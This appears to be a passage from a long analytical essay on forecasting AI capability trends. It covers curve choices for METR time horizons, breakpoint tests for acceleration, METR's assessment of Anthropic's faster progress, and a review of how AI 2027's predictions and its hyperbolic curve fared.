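The straight line and the quadratic give dates ten months apart for when AI will complete month-long tasks half the time, and about two and a half years apart for 125-year tasks. The curve with a ceiling fits past data as well as the other two, but it implies that AI will almost certainly never reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks. The choice of curve affects these forecasts far more than the uncertainty within any one curve.

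The post also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. A Bayesian fit starts with a *prior*, the range of values the analyst considers plausible, and revises it using the data. Here the revised range for the date of infinity was practically the same as the prior. METR's data contained no information about that date, so a firm date from such a fit probably comes from the prior.

Epoch AI's finding of a best curve is compatible with the post's failure to find one, because the post compared only smooth curves. Its author wanted to try a line with a break around the time of o1, similar to Epoch AI's best curve, but the newer data did not go back far enough. After Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that older data existed, the author added the early models and found a visible kink that no single smooth trend fit well. The four curves still scored within about three points of one another.

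Epoch AI's test is also harder than the post's. The post scored curves on results left out from anywhere in the period, where all four agree, while Epoch AI scored them on the months that followed, where they begin to diverge. An analyst choosing a curve for forecasting should use Epoch AI's kind of test. If several curves pass, the forecast should show the exponential alongside at least one curve that speeds up and one that levels off.

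### What would keep the trend exponential

Several curve shapes fit the data, so the choice between them depends largely on what is causing the growth. The simplest argument for an exponential trend is that the inputs grow exponentially. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together, these increase *effective compute*, the amount of computing that would be needed for the same result without better algorithms, about 11-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold.

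When effective compute grows exponentially, capability grows linearly if each equal gain requires multiplying compute by a fixed factor, and exponentially if capability is proportional to compute. Genewein and colleagues consider both possible, along with anything in between. The ECI shows linear growth, and METR's time horizon shows exponential growth.

The growth rates give a rough estimate of how slower spending growth would affect horizons. Suppose that the horizon doubles each time effective compute grows by a fixed multiple, and that the doubling time is now four months. If spending stayed level while hardware and algorithms kept improving, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year and the doubling time would lengthen to about 6.4 months. If algorithms also stopped improving, the doubling time would be about two years. In both cases the trend would slow but stay exponential rather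 than level off, so it would still be a straight line on METR's chart, with a gentler slope.

Spending growth will very likely slow at some point, because growing 2.5-fold a year means a hundredfold increase in five years. The effect could be larger than this estimate, since the experiments needed to find better algorithms also use computing power. The assumption of a fixed multiple is also doubtful, because computing power has grown fairly steadily for a decade while METR's doubling time fell from about seven months to about four. Something other than the quantity of compute must have changed, and the arrival of reasoning models is the obvious candidate.

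### A succession of technologies

A long exponential trend can consist of several S-shaped ones. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Each generation improved until it approached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The last generation, ramjets, levelled off at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and nobody had enough economic reason to develop a successor.

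Ge and colleagues give the same account of base models and reasoning, so the two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Both think that a single technology levels off. Ge and colleagues point out that METR's extrapolation amounts to predicting that new breakthroughs will keep coming, and say that only someone who knows the field can judge whether they will. The airspeed record shows that it also matters whether a candidate for the next technology exists and whether anyone will pay for it. AI developers currently have far stronger reasons to pay than aircraft makers had after the ramjet.

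For people who don't trust any theory of AI progress, Astral Codex Ten proposes *Lindy's law*, the rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Counting from 2019, the trend has lasted seven years, so the median guess is another seven. The blog puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%, because in a simple version of the rule the chance of continuing from year seven to year nine is 7/9, or 78%.

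The forecast from Lindy's law depends heavily on what counts as the trend. If the current trend began with the first reasoning models in late 2024, it was less than two years old for most of 2026, and the law gives about an even chance that the pace will change again within two years. Lindy's law is a useful reply to someone who expects a plateau this year for no particular reason, but it can't be used to choose which doubling time to extend.

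### Why growth could become faster than exponential

The main argument for a hyperbolic trend is that AI could speed up the research that improves it, so that the growth rate rises with capability. If the growth rate is proportional to h, the trend follows the hyperbolic formula with q = 1. A weaker effect gives a larger q. With q = 3, for example, the growth rate is proportional to the cube root of h, so it doubles only when the horizon becomes eight times as long.

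Genewein and colleagues consider hyperbolic growth possible but say that expecting it to last is a strong assumption. In real systems, obstacles usually slow growth long before the curve nears infinity, so the whole path looks S-shaped. They write that nobody knows when such obstacles will slow AI research, because its automation has only just begun. They recommend measuring how much of the research AI is doing.

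The 2024 acceleration is poor evidence for this feedback. Epoch AI links it to reasoning models, a change of method that would have raised the pace even if AI had contributed nothing to research. Feedback should keep accelerating progress, whereas Epoch AI's best fit has one change in pace followed by a steady rate. The recent speed-up at Anthropic is a better place to look for this feedback.

Horizons could also grow faster than exponentially without any feedback. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* argues that human skill hardly depends on the length of the task, so a programmer who can write short programs can also write long ones. If AI models acquire whatever lets people continue a long project, long tasks should at some point become no harder for them than short ones. The horizon would then shoot up even if the models' general ability were improving steadily.

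One definition of the horizon already produces something like this. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares models with human success rates instead of a fixed 50%. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so the horizon is the task length at which the model's success curve meets the human one. If the two curves are nearly parallel, a tiny improvement in the model can move that point enormously. The title's 444 billion minutes is about 844,000 years, but if well-motivated people would do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is only 36 minutes. That assumption moves the estimated date at which a model matches people at every length only from early to late 2026. On this definition, an infinite horizon means only that the model is as reliable on METR's tasks as the people METR timed.

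## Testing whether the rate of progress has changed

To test whether progress has sped up, an analyst usually fits one line to the models released before some date and another to those released after it, then compares the slopes. If only a handful of models have come out since that date, it is hard to tell a lasting change of pace from one good model or ordinary scatter.

### The two-part line

Let y be an index score or the logarithm of a horizon, and let T be the breakpoint. The full version of the fit is

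y = a + bt, before T

y = a + bt + s + d(t − T), from T onward

The old pace is b and the new pace is b + d, so the acceleration is the ratio (b + d)/b. A ratio of 1.9 means progress is 90% faster. For METR's horizons, the ratio compares doublings per year, so a 40% acceleration shortens a seven-month doubling time to five months.

The step, s, is optional. Without it, the two lines must meet at T, and any sudden jump in the scores is counted as part of the new slope. Including it separates the jump from the slope but requires more data. A line with its own level and slope passes exactly through any two later models, so at least three are needed to test whether the line is wrong.

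### How a step passes for a faster slope

Suppose an index has gained three points a quarter for years, and then a developer releases a model six points above the trend. Each quarterly model after that is also six points above the trend, so the pace is still three points a quarter. An analyst will still find a faster slope if they put the breakpoint at the last of the old models, keep the old line fixed and don't allow for a jump in level. With n models after the breakpoint, the least-squares fit adds 18/(2n + 1) points a quarter to the old pace.

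| Models after the breakpoint | Apparent acceleration after a six-point step | Apparent acceleration if the pace really doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 2 | 2.2 times | 2.0 times |
| 4 | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 8 | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |

With two later models, a step puts both six points above the old trend, while a doubling of the rate puts them three and six points above it. Scatter of a couple of points would hide the difference. By the fourth model, the gap is six points after a step and 12 after a doubling, which is much easier to see. It therefore helps to track the estimated ratio of the new rate to the old as models arrive, because it drifts down towards 1 after a step but holds steady after a real change of pace.

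### Searching for the breakpoint

Suppose eight quarterly models score 101, 104, 106, 107, 111, 115, 119 and 121. These invented scores come from steady growth of three points a quarter plus errors of at most two points, so the underlying pace never changes. Three splits leave at least three models on each side. With separate lines fitted before and after the split, the later slope is 1.4 times the earlier one if the split comes after the third model, 1.7 times after the fourth and 1.3 times after the fifth. An analyst who searched for the best-fitting pair of lines would split after the third model and report that progress became 44% faster. An analyst looking for the most striking result would split after the fourth and report 70%.

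The usual significance test assumes that the analyst chose the date of the break without looking at the scores. Trying many dates and keeping the best one makes a false alarm more likely. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Neighbouring breakpoints share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5%. To correct for the search, the analyst can generate many artificial series with the same scatter and no break, run the same search on each, and count how often the best split looks as good as the one in the real data. Choosing the date in advance, based on an event outside the data, avoids the problem.

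### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. It notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and with more reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful attempts.

The April date is only a weak objection to that explanation, even though OpenAI didn't release o1-preview and o1-mini until September. A two-part line without a step tends to date a change too early when capability also jumps at that point. If capability jumps by s points at time T and then gains d extra points a year, the steeper line crosses the old one s/d years before T. A jump of three points with seven extra points a year puts the crossing about five months before T, which matches the gap between April and September.

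Epoch AI's scores also allow a rough check that 2024 brought more than a single jump. In September 2024, o1-mini scored 136.4, about four points above the previous best. The best score then rose another 17.6 points in the 14 months to Gemini 3 Pro, or about 15 points a year. After a single jump, growth should have returned to its earlier pace, which was about eight points a year between GLaM, a Google model of December 2021, and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024.

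The estimate of the old pace is the weak part of this comparison because it depends on the starting model. Starting with GPT-3.5 in March 2022, instead of GLaM three months earlier, lowers the old pace to about four points a year and raises the acceleration from 1.9 times to 3.6 times. Epoch AI's interval for GLaM runs from 89 to 116, so we can't tell from the scores which start is better. An error in the old slope distorts the ratio as much as an error in the new one, though people tend to worry only about the new one.

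METR's horizons are open to the same kind of disagreement. The forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year* estimates that they grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown tenfold a year since. That is 1.6 doublings a year, then 3.3, an acceleration of 110% compared with Epoch AI's 40%. The post expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing costs, because spending on one kind of training can grow much faster than total spending only while it is a small share of the total. On this view, growth did speed up in 2024, but only temporarily.

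### The breakpoints in Anthropic's index

Anthropic ran its own two-part test in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report on testing published with the model). With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, growth on the AECI rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

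The two results describe almost the same rise in the index, but the choice of breakpoint changed how much time the analysts divided it by. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 134 days after releasing Opus 4.5 and 61 days after releasing Opus 4.6. At 28.8 points a year, the index rises 10.6 points in 134 days, and at 67.4 points a year, it rises 11.3 points in 61 days. The higher ratio rests on a single later model, the case shown in the first row of the invented table.

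Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. It placed Opus 4.7 one point above the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, within the usual scatter, and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the same line. This difference would fit with Mythos Preview scoring higher because of something the Opus models lacked, such as greater size. It is weak evidence about whether AI had begun to speed up research, since Mythos Preview could hardly have contributed much to a model released the following week. In April, therefore, nobody could tell whether Anthropic's index had jumped once or begun to rise faster, which is a separate question from whether Mythos Preview was a breakthrough.

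### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Seven months later, METR had access to more information. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the METR staff neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models.

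METR reported on 5 November that, in its main analysis, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of which models to fit. METR also varied its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An assumption that spreads out the top of the scale makes recent gains larger and the bend sharper, even though the models' answers are the same.

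| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The last row is a judgement about well-specified tasks, based partly on evidence that METR could not publish. It compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The range of 1.3 to 3 comes from METR, as thezvi quotes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). The range is an informal statement of what would not surprise the team, whose members disagreed, so it is not a confidence interval.

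Brinsa also cites a calculation by METR, based on figures in a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. Anthropic's own central estimate was a little below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

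### Why the unreleased models matter

Judging by Anthropic's public releases alone, Mythos Preview could have been a one-off jump. METR could also use models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

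The figures from April show why a few more months made such a difference. If Mythos Preview was a single step above an old trend of 13.6 points a year, later models should stay about six points above that trend. If the pace instead rose to 1.9 times the old one in October 2025, the gap should grow by about 12 points a year, reaching six points in April 2026 and 12 in October. Both accounts fit the 5.8 points that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview, but their predictions for October differ by six points.

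Results from the newer models support the faster slope. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it included newer unreleased models. If there had been only a single step, the estimate should have fallen as more models were added, as it did in the invented series. thezvi concludes that the internal scores rule out a step at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace. That goes slightly too far, since a second step in the autumn would have the same effect on the estimate, but a company that keeps taking steps at shorter intervals is in practice progressing faster.

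Unreleased models can also make the trend look steeper if they are dated differently from released ones. Developers use a model internally before launching it, so dating old models by launch and new ones by first internal use places the new ones too early. A two-month shift would equal 2.3 points of progress at the old pace. METR knew the date on which a model became available to most Anthropic employees, which according to Brinsa puts unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

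### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions simply add up, progress that is now twice as fast as before would be only about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Brinsa writes that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

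The interviews suggest how AI could have had such an effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI still helped mostly by assisting researchers rather than by working alone.

Staff also said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, they would describe only each person's own tasks, and an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up instead of a week may still have to wait for a training run. Staff could therefore be twelve times as productive at their own tasks while the company moves only twice as fast, so the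 doubling in the polls hardly shows that the company's pace doubled too.

### Was Anthropic only catching up?

A developer that has fallen behind can progress quickly for a while by catching up, even if the frontier isn't advancing any faster. METR accepts that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio.

Epoch AI's public scores support part of this explanation. Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024, scored 126.6, slightly ahead of GPT-4. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 146.4, 3.6 points behind GPT-5. Between those two releases, Anthropic's score rose by 12.5 points a year, while the best score from any developer rose by almost 15 points a year. Anthropic was therefore improving more slowly than the overall best score for most of METR's baseline period.

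If the frontier then kept rising at 14 points a year and Anthropic closed the whole gap within a year, Anthropic would gain 17.6 points, or 1.4 times its old pace. To reach 1.9 times, it would need to gain about 24 points, which would put it six points above the frontier's projected level. Catching up could therefore explain roughly half of the extra pace. This calculation is rough because Claude 3 Opus's score could be about eight points too high or four too low, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score is uncertain by about three points either way, and Anthropic's index uses other benchmarks besides the public ones.

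Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for METR's lower figure of 1.4 times, which includes all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate its progress, which would make 1.9 too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would inflate their scores and make Anthropic's gains look small by comparison. The public data don't show which explanation is right, and both could be.

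### Did other inputs grow faster?

Money, staff and computing power could also have sped up progress, and the effect could be wrongly attributed to AI. But these inputs would have had to grow faster than before. If an index rises in a straight line while inputs multiply by a fixed factor each year, the line gets steeper only if that factor rises. METR says it is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation.

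At the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues estimate for the field, effective compute rises about 11-fold a year, of which algorithms contribute a factor of three. If an index gains equal points from equal multiples of effective compute, progress at 1.9 times the pace requires growth of 11 to the power of 1.9, or about 100-fold a year. If hardware and spending kept to their old rates, algorithms would have to become about 26 times more efficient each year. These estimates are for the industry and may not fit Anthropic, but they show why METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely. METR gave diminishing returns and the dependence on compute as reasons to be surprised by one, in a text translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

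Hiring seems too small to explain such a large change in the efficiency of algorithms. Cheap AI labour is a better candidate because its supply can multiply within months. But if the required change is implausibly large, the index may have overstated the acceleration.

The growth rate of a total can also rise because its faster-growing parts come to make up more of it. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. Todd attributes much of this acceleration to Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. If OpenAI keeps growing 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic tenfold, their combined revenue grows 5.7-fold in a year that starts with Anthropic at a third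 of the total, and 6.8-fold in a year that starts with Anthropic at half.

A line through record-setting models can bend when a faster-improving developer overtakes the leader. METR avoided this problem by comparing Anthropic with its own past, but a single developer's progress can also speed up because it is catching up with the leader. No single choice of models avoids both problems, so it is worth running the test both ways, as METR did.

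### Progress on tasks that are easy to grade

Developers train heavily on tasks that are easy to grade, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. If Anthropic shifted its training further toward them in late 2025, its index would speed up more than its models' usefulness did. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* METR's own warning that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks and not extend to "messy" ones.

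The index could also err in the other direction, since METR found signs that AECI growth has at times understated the growth of real-world effects. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which could hide part of a strong model's gains. Neither point answers the objection. The best answer would be to compare the same models from 2024 to 2026 on messy tasks graded by people. Without that comparison, the claim that Anthropic's progress has doubled should be limited to well-specified tasks.

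### The public frontier has not sped up again

The field as a whole shows no comparable acceleration. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the public ECI frontier had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Over the first 14 months of that period, from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro, scores rose at about 15 points a year. If the frontier had doubled its pace in October 2025, the two-year average would have been about 21 points a year.

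This doesn't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic. The public index contains only models that outsiders can test, and the strongest evidence for a faster slope came from models Anthropic had kept private. A company that starts behind can also speed up for some time before it affects the record. But the claim that the pace of AI progress in general doubled in late 2025 relies on one company's internal index, and the public index points to a steady pace since the change in 2024. If the faster slope is real, it should show in public scores as Anthropic releases models of that strength. If those models land on the 14-point line, the case for a general acceleration will be weak.

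### The redacted evidence

Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from using all the evidence METR saw to choose between these explanations. Bot Mutiny lists what METR could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would need the estimates of algorithmic progress to check whether algorithms had become so much more efficient. Publishing the hidden evidence might not have settled the question, though, because METR says much of it had several plausible readings.

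There are smaller reasons for caution. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed both facts and acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

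Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to state exactly. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks". That analysis would be most useful if it included the AECI score and internal availability date of each model, released or not, because anyone could then move the breakpoint, add a step and check whether the 1.9 figure still holds.

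## Extending the line and checking past forecasts

An analyst extends a fitted line by starting at the latest horizon and applying the line's doubling time. METR's three doubling times for its newer tasks give very different forecasts when applied to Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, which was about 12 hours in February 2026.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
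| 196.5 days (models since 2019) | 43 hours | 158 hours | 570 hours |
| 130.8 days (models since 2023) | 83 hours | 574 hours | 4,000 hours |
| 88.6 days (models since 2024) | 209 hours | 3,600 hours | 63,000 hours |

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. After two years, the slowest forecast is a little less than a month of work and the fastest is almost 22 months. The fastest forecast is 4.8 times the slowest after one year, 23 times after two and 110 times after three. For doubling times D₁ and D₂, the ratio after time t is 2^(t/D₁ − t/D₂), so it grows exponentially.

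Unlike an error in the slope, an error in the starting horizon stays the same factor however far the analyst extends the line. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so for any given slope, the top of the forecast range is always about 12 times the bottom. The starting horizon therefore matters more than the choice among these slopes for about the first 19 months, and the slope matters more after that.

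Forecast dates vary much less than forecast lengths. A one-month horizon is 3.8 doublings above 12 hours. The line reaches it in January 2027 at the fastest pace, June 2027 at the middle one and February 2028 at the slowest. These dates span 13 months, while the forecast lengths differ by a factor of 23. METR's note on the method's limits gives 2030 as the date from the original paper's extrapolation. Even the slowest line now reaches one month about two years earlier than that, because it starts from a model well above the old trend.

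The median and range are more informative than the mean. A forecaster who gives the three paces equal weight gets a median of 574 hours after two years but a mean of about 1,450, most of which comes from the fastest case.

### What an extrapolation must state

A forecast that AI will "handle week-long projects by early 2027" is too vague to grade. To make it gradable, the forecaster has to state the measure, the success rate, the period the fit covers, the curve, the uncertainty interval and the conditions under which the forecast would count as wrong.

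Extending an exponential fitted to models released since 2023 gives the best public model a 50% horizon of 83 hours in February 2027, measured on METR's January 2026 tasks. METR's interval for the trend's doubling time, 107 to 161 days, gives a range of 58 to 128 hours. Including the uncertainty in the starting horizon widens the range to roughly 34 to 480 hours, if the two errors are independent. This range still leaves out the scatter of new models around the trend and the chance that an exponential is the wrong curve.

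The success rate alone can change the forecast several-fold. At METR's usual ratio, a 50% horizon of 83 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of 14 to 21 hours. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites Benjamin Todd's estimate, based on Anthropic's index, that the strongest models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Without a success rate, a reader can't tell whether the models complete such tasks 50% or 80% of the time.

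The example's three one-year forecasts would also be hard to check, because they all exceed 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement on those tasks. The forecaster would have to name a replacement test in advance, such as METR's longer tasks of November 2026, and explain how to compare its results with the old ones.

Stating what would count against a forecast is harder. *METR Time Horizons* derives a median of three years to AGI from tenfold yearly growth, but expects that growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning takes up more of the computing budget. Naming the cause is useful because readers can check it separately. But the post doesn't say what growth rate would contradict the forecast, so readers could take either a slowdown or continued tenfold growth in those two years as consistent with it.

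Forecasts of general AI also depend on what event they describe. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Rewording the same definition shifted the answers by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues also point out that too few AI forecasts have been resolved to show which forecasters are well calibrated.

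### An eight-hour forecast that was both right and wrong

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would complete eight-hour tasks on their own by mid-2026, as 陳 reports in *兩大研究證明！專家駁泡沫*. He was extending METR's chart, which used a 50% success rate. GPT-5 had reached 137 minutes that August, so the forecast required 1.8 doublings in just under 11 months, or one every six months, only slightly faster than METR's original trend.

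At 50% success, the eight-hour forecast came true early, with Opus 4.6 in February. METR's noise-adjusted estimate for that model is just under eight hours, but Claude Mythos Preview followed in April, and its entire interval is above eight hours.

At 80% success, METR's chart puts Mythos Preview at four hours, one doubling short of an eight-hour day. The forecast also looks wrong for work inside a laboratory. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 13% of research tasks of four to eight hours in March 2026 and 35% in October. Models therefore could not reliably do a day's work in mid-2026, although Schrittwieser was right if "complete" means succeeding half the time on METR's tasks. He deserves credit for the forecast at 50% success, the rate in the data he used, but it was not a successful forecast of reliable work.

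He also predicted that at least one model would match human experts in many industries by the end of 2026, and that models would often surpass them by the end of 2027. He based this on GDPval, an OpenAI evaluation covering 44 occupations in nine industries, with tasks from professionals who had 14 years' experience on average. Claude Opus 4.1 almost matched the experts on it in 2025, so the 2026 forecast required only a small improvement if it is judged by GDPval. But a near-tie on GDPval is not strong evidence for the forecast if matching experts means being able to do their jobs.

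Forecasters who predict benchmark scores well may not predict general AI well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on FrontierMath. But a forecaster can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think general AI is far off, if they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it. The article concludes that forecasters as a group shouldn't revise their views much after overshooting.

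### How AI 2027 fared in its first year

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the actual pace of events with the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. It expresses the result as a multiplier, where 1 means events kept to the schedule and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that a leading company would be valued at $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April and $500 billion in October, so two months of predicted growth took about six.

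The authors estimate that progress on their quantitative predictions was about 65% of the forecast pace. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The authors prefer the category averages because they consider computing power less central, even though this lowers the estimate.

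Individual predictions were too high on some measures and too low on others. AI 2027 predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. Participants in a separate forecasting survey predicted 88% by the end of the year, and the actual figure was 81%. But OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, above the $18 billion AI 2027 predicted, and the survey's participants underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

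AI's contribution to software research was well behind AI 2027's schedule, partly because the forecast started too high. After AI 2027 came out, METR published a controlled trial in which experienced developers took longer with AI tools than without them. AI Futures Project replied to a commenter that the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what it had assumed for the start of the year, so the grade was "arguably" too harsh. This is a fair defence of the predicted growth, but the predicted level was still wrong, and a lower starting level delays every later milestone.

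The authors use their grade to revise the scenario's dates. At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 become 32, and the 33 months to December 2027 become 51. The scenario's rise from full coding automation to superintelligence, which originally took up 2027, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Using the 84% median instead, without that allowance, would end the period in mid-2028. The method assumes that the scenario got the sequence of events right and only the speed wrong.

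A central version of the original model that keeps to AI 2027's schedule predicts an 80% coding horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Reaching that from Mythos Preview's four hours in April would take 4.9 doublings in less than nine months, or one every 55 days. Naam's comparison implies an index-based 80% horizon of only about nine hours for OpenAI's models, nearly four doublings short. AI 2027 also depicted AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. That prediction looks more accurate, because METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, though AI was not the only cause.

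### The dispute over AI 2027's curve

The forecast behind AI 2027 gave about 40% probability to an exponential trend and about 40% to a faster one, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. A computational physicist who went through the code found little justification for the faster curve. The central version starts in early 2025 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time, T₀, of 4.5 months. If α is the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks, the number of doublings after t months is

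n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α)

With α = 0.1, the curve is hyperbolic, with q of about 6.6, and reaches infinity at t = T₀/α = 45 months.

The trend's shape affects the forecast most at long horizons. The model's target was a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and as cheaply. One of the two main forecasters thought this required a horizon of a month and a half, and the other thought it required a horizon of ten years.

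| Horizon required | Time to reach it with a constant doubling time | Time to reach it if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |

With a constant doubling time, the two forecasters' dates would be more than two years apart. The faster curve reduces the gap to about eight months, so their large disagreement about what a superhuman coder needs hardly affects their dates.

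The same feature makes the forecast depend very little on its starting point, present AI ability. One reader cut the initial horizon 60-billion-fold, from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely arrival date, with a median of 2035. In the central version of the faster curve, that change lowers the starting point by almost 36 doublings but delays reaching a horizon of a month and a half by only 15 months. With a constant doubling time, the delay would be more than 13 years.

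The forecast gave several reasons for expecting shorter doubling times. One was that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks. The physicist doubted that this holds for AI models, which have many more examples of short tasks to learn from. Another reason was that companies were releasing models sooner after training. But if older models waited longer for release, the early points should be dated earlier, which makes recent progress slower than it looks. Eli Lifland, a co-author, agreed to remove that argument.

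The physicist also found that the model's "exponential" option was not exponential, because the simulation had AI speeding up research under every option. Run backwards, the simulation implied that research was about two-thirds faster in early 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had put AI's contribution over that period at 3% to 30%.

Lifland checked the critique before publication and accepted several points, but disagreed with others on method. His updated model treated the 10% as uncertain instead of fixed. The team replied that it preferred a different method, which first estimates when AI will master RE-Bench and then adds the time needed for the remaining skills. The physicist answered that this method uses the same horizon curve for its middle stage. The team's defence is stronger against the objection that the curve becomes infinite on a particular date, because the model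 stops using the curve once it reaches a superhuman coder. It doesn't answer the objection about the months before that point, when the curve has already shortened the forecast by years.

Separately, a widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model, and its caption gave each doubling as 15% easier, not 10%. Lifland compared the graph with actual simulations and agreed that it did not represent them. The error made a large difference when the team graded itself. In 2025, the measured 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central AI 2027 trajectory, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph.

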